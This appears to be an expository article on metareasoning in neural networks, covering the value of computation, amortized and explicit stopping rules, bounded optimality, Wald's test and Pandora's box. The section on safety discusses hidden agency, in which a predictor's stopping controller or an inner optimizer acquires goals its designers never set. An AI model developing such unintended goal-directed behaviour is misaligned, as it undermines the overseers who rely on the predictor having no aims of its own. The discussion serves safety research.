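# Amortized and explicit metareasoning in networks that budget their own computation

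## What does it mean for a network to budget its own computation?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and answer. Psychologists study it in people, and computer scientists have used it to steer game-playing programs since the late 1980s. Some neural networks now do a version of it too, spending more computation on some problems than on others without anyone outside the network setting the amount. Researchers disagree about how networks can do this well. A network may have to estimate what further computation is worth and compare that with answering at once, or it may be able to rely on learned cues, such as the apparent difficulty of the problem or its confidence in its current answer.

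A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of reasoning before it answers. Suppose a user asks one for the cheapest combination of train tickets. After a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), it has an answer that is probably right. It can give that answer now or write another thousand tokens to check it. Checking might catch a mistake, but it costs money and keeps the user waiting. *MetaCtrl* (2026) starts from the observation that longer reasoning often fails to improve the answer, while cutting it short hurts performance on problems that need it.

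The same decision arises wherever a system can vary how much work it does per problem. Some networks pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, and a halting gate, a small output of the network, determines after each loop whether another follows. Other systems sample several answers to a question and take a vote, so the amount of computation depends on the number of samples. *Where Cognition Lives* (2026) includes voting, search and repeated sampling among the ways to adjust computation, along with architectures that vary their depth. A system may also choose between methods, such as sending a question to a small model or a large one. That choice concerns how to think rather than how long, but psychologists have treated it the same way. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe work by Lieder and Griffiths in which a person learns to predict which mode of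 reasoning suits which type of problem.

### What a computation is worth

The idea of choosing computations by their expected payoff, as one would choose actions, dates from 1968. As Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) recount in *Selecting Computations*, Matheson borrowed it from the theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker, and I. J. Good independently proposed it for controlling search in chess. Some twenty years later Russell and Wefald extended it to whole sequences of computations (a metalevel decision process) and tried it out on the board game Othello. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation as

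$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $c$ is a computation, say the next thousand tokens, and $b$ is the system's current state of belief. $U(a)$ is the utility of giving answer $a$, so $\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]$ is the expected utility of stopping now and giving the answer that looks best. The computation will move the system to a new state of belief $b'$, which can't be known in advance, so the outer expectation averages over the possible states using their probabilities $P(b'\mid c)$. In each one, the system would again choose the answer that looks best, $a'$. The bracket is the expected improvement in the final result, and $\mathrm{cost}(c)$ is what the computation uses up, measured in units of utility. A system that follows the theory performs the computation with the highest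 value and stops when none has a value above zero.

Suppose a right answer about the tickets earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each thousand tokens of computation deducts 0.05 points. The model has two candidate answers, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so its expected score if it stops now is 0.60. Suppose also that another thousand tokens will, with equal chance, either raise the probability of A to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. In the second case the model switches to B, which then has probability 0.7. The expected score before the deduction is therefore 0.80, the average of 0.9 and 0.7. This is 0.20 higher than stopping now, so the thousand tokens have a net value of 0.15 and the model should continue.

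All of that gain comes from the chance that the model will switch its answer. If the same tokens could only move its confidence in A from 0.6 to 0.65 or 0.55, the model would answer A either way. Its confidence would change, but the improvement would be zero and the value of the computation would be −0.05. Because the model could start at 0.6 in either case, that confidence alone doesn't determine whether more computation would help.

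The formula evaluates only the next step, but some computations are useful only in combination. Suppose the first thousand tokens set up a calculation and the second thousand produce its result. The first thousand alone have a value of −0.05, but both together add 0.20 to the expected reward, with a compute penalty of 0.10. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) handles such cases by comparing the value of stopping with a continuation value, which is the expected reward, minus the compute penalty, of computing one more step and then acting optimally. In this example, the continuation value is 0.70 and the value of stopping is 0.60, so the model should continue even though the next step alone has a negative value.

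### Doing the work in advance

Working out such values at every step takes a lot of computation. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, call the optimal selection of computations intractable. The obvious alternative is to do the work once, ahead of time, and reuse the result, which is what "amortized" means. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the word to its ordinary sense of spreading out a cost. Training a network to map a problem straight to its solution takes a lot of computation, but each solution afterwards takes little. In his example, which uses a network that models images of handwritten digits, solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch takes 8 seconds, and the trained predictor reaches the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos calls models "fully amortized" if they never use the objective at run time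 and "semi-amortized" if they do, usually over several iterations.

In budgeting, amortized metareasoning means applying at run time a rule that training or analysis fixed earlier, without estimating and comparing values. Here "amortized" describes only how the network decides how much to reason. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes test-time compute as un-amortized inference, because the model deliberates anew for every query. This is true of generating the tokens, but the rule that determines how many to generate can still be amortized, so a model may reason at great length without ever estimating the value of continuing.

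### Four designs for one decision

Explicit metareasoning is the most laborious way to settle the ticket question. It estimates the value of stopping and of continuing at run time, then chooses the option with the higher value. The system might simulate the next stretch of reasoning several times, or calculate from a model of what such stretches tend to reveal. Here it calculates the value of continuing as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.75, compares that with 0.60 for stopping, and continues. The estimate itself must take little computation. If it takes as much work as three thousand tokens, it reduces the value by 0.15 and cancels the advantage of continuing. A related recent system is the agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which chooses what to work on next in a separate step. At the main budget settings, it beat direct control in every matched comparison across four benchmarks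 and three frontier models. However, a separate step doesn't necessarily involve calculating values, since a language model could also make the choice by habit.

In a learned value comparison, a trained module estimates the value of each option in a single pass. It might output 0.62 for stopping and 0.71 for continuing. Both estimates are inaccurate, but the model continues because the second is larger. Callaway and colleagues built an early system along these lines. They used the fact that the value of the information a computation brings lies between two quantities that are easier to determine, the value of one more piece of information and the value of knowing everything. Their algorithm was close to optimal on three kinds of problem, including deciding when to stop.

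A module can also estimate the difference directly. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a network that predicts the consequences of candidate plans and can refine each prediction in up to four loops. Its halting gate allows another loop as long as the predicted gain exceeds a fixed threshold. During training, "gain" means a reduction in prediction error, which is only a proxy for choosing a better plan. The approach is a hybrid of amortized and explicit metareasoning, because the network learns to estimate the gain during training but still compares it with the threshold at run time.

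A learned stopping policy maps the network's whole current state directly to stop or continue, without working out the value of either. For the tickets, it might output a probability of 0.9 for continuing, and nothing inside the network has to correspond to 0.60 or 0.75. Such a policy can still be exactly right. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* characterizes the best stopping behaviour as a region in the space of states, made up of all the states in which continuing is worth no more than stopping. A network that has learned the boundary of that region stops in the same places as one that works out both values. Learned control can also cover more than stopping. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) train an agent that learns when, where and how to think, and it outperformed several baselines in two families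 of environments.

The design that needs the least computation is a single-cue rule, which compares one signal with a fixed threshold. If the rule is to stop once confidence reaches 0.8, a model with 0.6 confidence in the ticket answer continues. The threshold can be learned in training or derived mathematically. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work by Hammar and colleagues on self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises its own output. They treated revision as an optimal stopping problem and obtained a threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain.

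All four designs make the same decision about the tickets, but their decisions differ if the penalty rises to 0.25 points per thousand tokens without any retraining. The explicit calculation then gives 0.55 for continuing, and the model stops at once. The model also stops if a module predicts only the gain and the penalty is subtracted separately. If the module instead learned to predict values with the old penalty already subtracted, its prediction is wrong and the model continues. The stopping policy also continues as before unless it was trained with the penalty as an input, and the confidence rule does so until somebody changes the threshold.

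### Charging for tokens during training

Developers often charge a model for its tokens while they train it. It is tempting to conclude that the trained model weighs benefit against cost when it runs. The method of De Sabbata and colleagues is a good place to see why this does not follow. They reward a chain of thought $z$, written for a question $x$ whose right answer is $y$, with

$$R = \log \pi(y\mid z,x)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\, l(z)$$

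where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer with the chain or without it, $l(z)$ is the length of the chain in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the price, 0.1 in their experiments. The model writes four chains for each question. The method discards those that score below the average for that question and trains the model to imitate the rest, then repeats the cycle, five times in all. The result was a real saving. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 146 tokens per question on average, against 215 under a similar method that looks only at whether the answer is right, with accuracy about the same (63.5 against 61.9 percent). It also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones.

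The model cannot compute the reward at run time because the reward depends on the right answer, $y$, which the model does not have. Even in training, the reward only selects which reasoning chains to use as examples, and the weights are then updated by training the model to imitate them. The model learns to write briefly where brief chains did well. This tendency could reflect an internal estimate of benefit, or something as crude as a response to the surface features of an arithmetic problem.

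*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two ways of using a reward function in reinforcement learning. A planner that searches through possible moves uses it when choosing a move, while a learned policy is updated with it during training and then generalizes from what was rewarded. Similarly, training a network with a penalty on computation doesn't guarantee that the network weighs that penalty when it runs. The reverse inference also fails, because an engineer can attach a controller that compares values to a network trained without such a penalty.

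Writing more on harder problems is also not enough to show that a model budgets its computation. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) uses existing records of people and reasoning models on the same tasks to separate registering difficulty from allocating further work. On visual puzzles, the models tended to write longer reasoning chains where people took longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. Within a given puzzle, however, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The data include only one run per model and puzzle, so the within-puzzle comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. The contrast was also less clean on a relational reasoning task. Still, models can evidently track difficulty and yet write the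 most on attempts that fail.

To study more than a network's behaviour, researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity, such as difficulty or expected success, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it to decide when to stop.

### Why the mechanism matters for safety

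Some safety proposals rely on predictors that have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability of statements given a body of data. Its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, and the aim is to keep it free of implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified. In an earlier account of the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the predictor can deliberate for a variable time, so something has to end the deliberation. If ending it well required a utility-guided controller, which selects among options by scoring them on an internal measure of value, every good predictor of this sort would contain a candidate for hidden agency. An amortized rule that worked as well would remove the need for such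 a controller. Even so, Millidge thinks it possible that amortized training produces a direct optimizer somewhere inside the network, for problems where that is the best way to find the answer. Bengio and colleagues also discuss this kind of inner optimizer, and argue that a dangerous one would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors that is rare among possible predictors and that training never rewards.

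## How does explicit metareasoning choose computations, and what does it cost?

To compare computations by their value, a system needs a precise statement of the choice it faces. Hay and colleagues gave one, the metalevel decision process, which much later work has adopted. The state is the list of results that computations have produced so far. From any state, the system can run another computation, which adds a result to the list and costs a fixed amount $c$, or it can stop. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of the action that now looks best. A policy is a rule that picks a move in every state, and its expected score from state $s$ is

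$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N)-c\,N\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of computations the policy runs before stopping, $S_N$ is the state in which it stops, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of action $i$ given the results in that state. In the ticket example, the actions are answers A and B, a computation is a stretch of a thousand tokens, and $c$ is 0.05.

Choosing which move to simulate resembles the problem of a gambler who tries several slot machines to find the best one, and game-playing programs have often used algorithms designed for that problem. But a gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a move that looks poor can still be worth investigating. The slot-machine algorithms also have no rule for stopping. Hay and colleagues tested a program on a small Go board that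 chose its top-level simulations by their estimated value and stopped when the estimate fell below a threshold. It won up to 64 percent of its games against a version that used a slot-machine algorithm.

### How far ahead to look

The value of perfect information is the gain from learning the right answer. Choosing the right tickets would score 1, and stopping now scores 0.60, so perfect information is worth 0.40. No amount of computation can gain more. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. Here that is 0.40/0.05, or eight stretches of a thousand tokens. The limit applies only to the average. In one sampling problem they describe, the evidence can stay balanced for any length of time, and the best policy keeps sampling while it does.

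Finding the best policy requires looking ahead through every possible sequence of results, so programs usually approximate it. Under the myopic rule, a program values each computation as if no other could follow it, and stops if none is worth running on that assumption. The rule fails when only several results together would change the program's choice.

Suppose a program must choose between a method that works 70 percent of the time and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It can simulate the new method, with a penalty of 0.005 per run. The new method's expected success rate is initially 50 percent. One success raises that to 67 percent, still below 70, so no single simulation can change the choice and the myopic rule stops immediately. But two successes in a row raise the estimate to 75 percent. This has a one in three chance of happening,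 so the average gain is about 0.017. The program runs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so the average penalty is 0.0075, which is less than the gain, and the plan is worth carrying out.

Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy computes wherever the myopic rule does, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Callaway and colleagues note that the rule is exactly right when returns diminish, meaning that each computation improves the result by less than the one before.

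The myopic rule also gives a limit on how long the best policy can run. If the rule would stop in some state and in every state that could follow, the best policy stops there too. In the example, this means the best policy stops after at most 39 simulations, whatever their results. A program can then compute the whole best policy by reasoning backwards from the end, but the work grows with the square of $1/c$, so halving the penalty $c$ for each simulation roughly quadruples it.

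Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only computations about one option at a time. In a test with 25 options, it did significantly better than every alternative they tried, while the myopic rule soon got stuck at a point where no single result could change its choice.

### Learning to weigh the estimates

In planning, one computation can bear on many possible plans, and the blinkered policy no longer applies directly. Callaway and colleagues designed their algorithm, Bayesian metalevel policy search, to handle such problems too. It starts from the two limits on the value of information, the myopic value below and the value of perfect information above. In a problem with many unknowns the upper limit can be far too high, because a sensible system would investigate only a few of them. The algorithm therefore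 adds the value of perfect information about just those unknowns that the computation bears on. It estimates the value of a computation $k$ in belief state $b$ as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}(k,b)=w_1\mathrm{VOI}_1(k,b)+w_2\mathrm{VPI}(b)+w_3\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(k,b)-w_4\,\mathrm{cost}(k)$$

$\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the myopic value, $\mathrm{VPI}$ the value of perfect information, and $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ its restricted version. The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1 and accounts for the cost of the computations that may have to follow.

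During training, the program sets the weights by trying one set on simulated problems, recording the average reward minus a penalty for computation, and using its records to pick a promising set to try next. The weights stay fixed at run time, but in every state the program must still recalculate the estimate for each available computation and compare the results before deciding whether to continue computing or stop.

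The simplest of the three test problems was a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a stock will rise. The program gained 1 for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. It could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before answering. Its score was at most 5.19 percent below the best policy's. Wherever the best policy used more than one piece of evidence, the program beat the myopic rule by between 6.78 and 35.8 percent.

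This problem was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values of computation and find the weights that best fitted them. With a penalty of 0.001 per piece of evidence, the best fit gave perfect information a weight of 0.76 and the myopic value 0.46. With a penalty of 0.1, perfect information had no weight, and the fit was the myopic rule. So the right weights depend on the penalty, and weights learned at one penalty may not suit another, even though the formula subtracts the penalty explicitly.

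In the other two problems, the program also had to choose what to compute. One offered two to five options with unknown success rates, and each computation simulated one option. The other required a plan through a branching tree, and each computation revealed the reward at one place in the tree. The table gives average rewards after subtracting the penalty for computation. The planning figures are per step of the plan.

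| How the program chose computations | Choosing an option | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.6596 | too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.6559 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not reported |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The algorithm reached 99.1 percent of the best possible score in choosing an option. On the two smallest sizes of tree, where the researchers could compute the best policy, it reached 98.4 percent. The Deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to predict the value of each move directly from the state, without the formulas for the value of information. It did worse than the myopic rule even though it trained on more than 200,000 episodes, over five times as many as the algorithm needed. This is only weak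 evidence against learned value comparisons, because the researchers tested a single off-the-shelf network.

These scores leave out the work of calculating the estimates. Callaway and colleagues counted it in a further test, in which an emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing which to run took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30. Even when the researchers assumed that each choice took 3.6 seconds, metareasoning left time for at most one fewer simulation. The resulting decisions were better than those based on spreading the simulations evenly over the cities.

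Weather simulations are unusually well suited to explicit metareasoning, because even the shortest takes hundreds of thousands of times as long to run as to choose. One loop through a network, or one token, takes far less work, which leaves much less time to choose it. The algorithm also needs an exact model of how each computation will change the system's beliefs, and it is hard to see where such a model would come from for the next thousand tokens of a chain of reasoning. Finally, the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

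### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. A system that chooses its computations by their value should therefore also choose how much effort to put into estimating those values, which requires another estimate, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts this regress among the best-known paradoxes in the study of agents with limited resources. Horvitz and Breese (2021), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, which dates from about 1990, treat it as a problem of dividing limited resources between metareasoning and carrying out a solution.

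Lin, Kolobov and colleagues analyzed how hard metareasoning is for an agent that must act as well as plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015). At each step the rover can follow its current plan or pause to improve it. The better choice depends on both the state of the world and the state of the planning program, so they combined the two into one larger decision problem. They proved that solving it is at most polynomially harder than planning, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the planner's own running time.

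The proof gives a procedure: run the planner to the end, record every state it passes through, build the larger problem from the record, and solve that problem by standard methods. The result has little practical use, and Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". By the time the agent has set up the problem of how long to plan, it may have finished planning. If it can't foresee how the planner will progress, it has to learn this by trial and error, which takes even more computation. Metareasoning also takes appreciably longer than the planning it controls, so the agent must divide its time between the two, which starts the regress.

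Choosing computations is even harder when the agent doesn't know how its environment works. Godara, Aléman and Yu (2024), in *Metareasoning in uncertain environments*, studied repeated choices between simple gambles with unknown odds. The number of states to consider grew exponentially with the number of rounds and gambles, and they had to prune the problem to get even an approximate answer. They also note that theories of metareasoning usually describe the best policy but neglect how an agent would arrive at it, whether through evolution, development or calculation on the spot.

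Lin and colleagues fell back on a myopic approximation. They assumed that the next round of planning would improve the program's estimates by no more than the last round did. The program uses this limit to decide whether the improvement would outweigh the penalty for another round. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of available actions. On a simulated grid with strong winds, the program beat even the best-tuned fixed rules, such as planning for a set number of rounds and then acting, at every penalty they tried. It did poorly on a grid where the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it was planning. Looking several rounds ahead hurt performance because prediction errors accumulated.

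The regress is a strong objection to optimal metareasoning but a much weaker one to approximate metareasoning, because a system can end the regress at any level by accepting a quick, roughly correct estimate.

### Learning how a planner progresses

A system can make the estimate with less computation by learning in advance how its planner usually progresses. A performance profile describes how good a planner's solution tends to be after a given amount of time. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) adds to the profile some features of the planner's internal state and a description of the problem, including the penalty for planning time. A Deep Q-network learns from this information whether to continue planning. In each training episode, a planner works on a random problem in rounds, and after each round the network either continues or executes the current plan. It receives a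 penalty for every round and a final penalty for executing the plan. The network learns to predict the total penalty for each choice and picks the lower one. Consulting the network takes almost no time.

The researchers also tried a version that measured the quality of the current plan before each decision. The measurements were accurate, but they made thinking take 50 to 100 percent more computation. In one of the two test domains, a hunt for undersea treasure, this version learned to stop thinking very early every time. The network without the measurements did significantly better on 1,000 new problems, both there and on a simulated race track. The same type of network had done badly in Callaway and colleagues' test, but that test compared it with exact formulas for the value of information, which a practical planner doesn't have.

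The description of the problem also mattered, since performance fell significantly in both domains when Budd and colleagues withheld it. In the treasure hunt, a network given the description tended to stop earlier as the penalty for thinking rose. A trained network can therefore adjust to the penalty without simulating what further computation would bring, at least if the penalty varied during training and is among the network's inputs.

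### The best program for a machine

In the 1980s, researchers had already considered moving the work out of run time. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. A computer must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Ventilating her unnecessarily may lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, but if her lungs are failing and treatment comes late, she may have a cardiac arrest. The computer can refine its estimate of the probability of failure, but the delay may harm her. Valuing that refinement requires knowing how much the computer's estimates tend to shift with further calculation. Horvitz and colleagues proposed to improve this knowledge offline, by analysing how the calculation proceeds on the kinds of problem the system is likely to face.

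In compilation, a designer works out good responses beforehand and stores them as rules that link situations to actions. In *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz combines this design-time analysis with whatever analysis remains tractable at run time.

Compiled rules of this kind are still shortcuts to what a full calculation would recommend. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, which applies to programs instead of single decisions:

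$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

$M$ is a particular machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that can run on it, $\mathbf{E}$ is the range of environments the machine may meet, weighted by probability, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ in those environments. A best program always exists, even if no machine can carry out perfect metareasoning. Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. The standard also removes the regress, because the delay from deliberating about its own deliberation already counts in a program's score.

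The designer uses the utility function in this definition to compare programs. A program may contain a representation of it, but Russell and Subramanian add that "this is by no means required". They proved what the best program looks like in some simple cases. In one, a machine has a stock of decision procedures, each with a known running time and average quality, and every second of running time reduces utility by the same amount. The best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost to its running time, and the designer identifies that procedure once, in advance. For example, if one procedure scores 0.80 in 2 seconds and another scores 0.90 in 5 seconds, the slower one is better when each second reduces utility by 0.02 (0.80 against 0.76), and the faster one is better when each second reduces it by 0.05 (0.70 against 0.65).

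If a deadline may come at any moment, the best program can be a fixed sequence that runs quick procedures before slow ones. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads addresses with neural networks and must finish each letter before the next arrives. They used dynamic programming to find the best sequence of networks in advance. At about six letters a minute, that sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

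These proofs cover only programs that run a fixed sequence of procedures, and they treat the quality of each procedure as an average over all inputs. Such a program can't detect that one address is unusually hard to read and spend longer on it. A more flexible program could, but the proofs don't establish whether the best such program would estimate and compare values at run time. Bounded optimality permits metareasoning when its benefit outweighs the computation it uses, but the definition doesn't require metareasoning.

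Russell and Subramanian also constructed a program for any kind of time pressure. It runs a series of procedures, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last. In their simple model, if it runs on a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program built for the time pressure that actually applies. When there is no deadline but delay lowers the value of the result at a constant rate, the program also needs to know when to stop, which depends on that rate. Russell and Subramanian therefore give it an aspiration level, a quality threshold that the designer has computed in advance for that rate. Under this single-cue rule, the program stops as soon as it completes a procedure whose quality reaches the threshold.

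## When is a fixed confidence threshold the best possible rule?

In some problems, no rule can do better than a fixed threshold such as Russell and Subramanian's aspiration level. The clearest example is the sampling problem in which evidence can stay balanced for any length of time. Hay and colleagues sketch the problem briefly, and it is small enough to work out by hand.

### Sampling until the evidence tips

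A program must choose between a known option, which succeeds half the time, and an uncertain one, which succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time. At the start the two rates are equally likely. The program can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, at a price of $c$ per simulation. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are

$$2^{s}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{f}=2^{\,s-f}$$

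A success is twice as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, and a failure is half as likely. Each success therefore doubles the odds of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so ten successes and nine failures give the same odds as a single success. Because the difference $s-f$ determines these odds, and therefore the probabilities of all later results, the best policy depends only on that difference. The program keeps sampling while the difference is close to zero and stops when it is large enough in either direction.

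Suppose the program stops at a difference of 2, when the rate favoured by the evidence has an 80 percent probability of being the true one. If the evidence favours the higher rate, the program picks the uncertain option, which has an expected success rate of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60. If the evidence favours the lower rate, it picks the known option, which has a success rate of 0.50. These two outcomes are equally likely at the start, so the average success rate is 0.55.

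The first simulation always moves the difference to 1 in one direction or the other. The next returns it to zero with probability 4/9 or moves it to 2 with probability 5/9. (Hay and colleagues mistakenly give 1/3 for the probability of returning to zero.) The program therefore runs 9/5 pairs of simulations on average, or 3.6 simulations, and the net value of the rule is $0.55-3.6c$. The same reasoning gives the values of stopping earlier or later.

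| Stop at a difference of | Confidence | Net value | At $c=0.005$ | At $c=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | $0.528-c$ | 0.523 | 0.518 |
| 2 | 80% | $0.550-3.6c$ | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 89% | $0.565-7c$ | 0.530 | 0.495 |

With a penalty of 0.005, the best rule is to stop at 80 percent confidence, and with a penalty of 0.01, it is to stop at 67 percent. A program that follows either rule only has to keep a count and compare it with a fixed number. It makes the same choices as a program that calculates all the values at run time, without having to calculate any of them.

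A difference of 2 is the best threshold only when the penalty for simulating is between about 0.0044 and 0.0085. From there up to about 0.028, a difference of 1 is best, and above that the program shouldn't simulate at all. At a penalty of 0.03, choosing the known option immediately would score 0.50, while waiting for a difference of 2 would score 0.442.

In the ticket example, the next step could be either valuable or useless at a confidence of 0.6. That can't happen here, because two states with the same confidence have the same future.

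A fixed confidence threshold is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. An inspector updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops when the odds pass an upper or lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test also suits language models that answer a question many times and take a majority vote. Such votes often use 40 to 64 samples per question. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, used the test to stop sampling once the answers were consistent enough, and got comparable accuracy with substantially less computation. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, worked out the rule for a model that gives one of two answers, the more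 common one with a known probability $p$. To reach a confidence of $1-\delta$ that the leading answer is the more common one, sampling should stop when its lead in the count reaches

$$\left\lceil\frac{\log\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}\right\rceil$$

With $p=2/3$ and a required confidence of 80 percent, the lead is 2, as in the example above. With $p=0.6$ and 95 percent, it is 8.

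When more than two answers are possible, the exact calculation soon becomes too slow because its running time grows with the factorial of the number of distinct answers. Huang and colleagues proved that counting the two most frequent answers and pooling the rest is enough. As the required confidence approaches 100 percent, this shortcut needs no more samples than the exact calculation. The method requires an estimate of how concentrated the model's answers tend to be, which developers can make from its record on similar questions. It identifies only the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong, and it takes the required confidence as given instead of deriving it from a trade-off between accuracy and computation.

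### Pandora's box

In Wald's test, all the evidence bears on one question. Often a program instead produces separate candidates and keeps the best. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher he called Pandora. She faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward $X$ drawn from a known distribution and a fee $c$ for opening it. She can stop at any time and take the best reward found so far. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value $z$ (he called it a reservation price), defined by

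$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-z,\,0)\big]=c$$

If Pandora already holds a reward equal to a box's reservation value $z$, the expected improvement from opening the box equals the fee, so she is indifferent between opening it and leaving it closed. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

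In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Without the interest that Weitzman also includes, the expected net value is 62.5 for alpha alone and only 28 for omega alone. But omega's reservation value is 140 and alpha's is 70, so the company should try omega first. Starting with omega yields 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha, because the company doesn't need to develop alpha if omega succeeds.

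Each box's reservation value depends only on that box, and calculating it requires looking just one step ahead. This myopic rule, which can stop too early in other problems, is enough here because the boxes are independent and opening one reveals its whole reward. Weitzman warns that the result depends heavily on such assumptions and does not readily generalize. He leaves out complications such as correlated rewards, projects that the searcher can abandon halfway, and deadlines.

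Sampling answers from a language model is an especially simple case, since every box has the same distribution and therefore the same reservation value. Suppose a separate model rates each answer, and the ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the system loses 0.02 points for each answer it samples, the reservation value is 0.8, so it should stop at the first answer rated 0.8 or higher, which takes five answers on average. If the deduction falls to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the average to ten answers.

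Nobody knows the distribution of ratings for a new prompt in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it during sampling. After a minimum number of answers, their program fits a curve to the ratings above the median to predict how often a much better answer would appear. It then calculates a reservation value that errs on the high side, so that it keeps sampling while the estimate is uncertain. Because ratings for different prompts are on different scales, the program compares each answer with its estimate of the top 1 percent for that prompt.

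Kalayci and colleagues tested this method on 200 prompts with four language models and two scoring models. At demanding quality targets, it matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while using 15 to 35 percent fewer. The calculation takes less than a hundredth of a second, which is negligible compared with generating an answer. *BEACON* (2025) describes a similar method, which updates its estimates of the mean and spread of the ratings after each answer and stops when the expected gain from another is smaller than the penalty for drawing it.

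These programs still compare the best rating with a threshold to decide when to stop, but the threshold now changes, and calculating it requires estimating the value of another sample. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of ways of learning about the rewards during the search. So Weitzman's rule keeps its form when the program learns, but the program must again do some explicit metareasoning at run time.

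That calculation can be amortized too. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, consider a firm that sends each request to one language model after another until an answer is good enough. Their method learns to predict each model's reservation value directly from features of the request, without estimating the full distribution of that model's answers and prices. They prove that, under certain conditions, the total loss relative to the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero.

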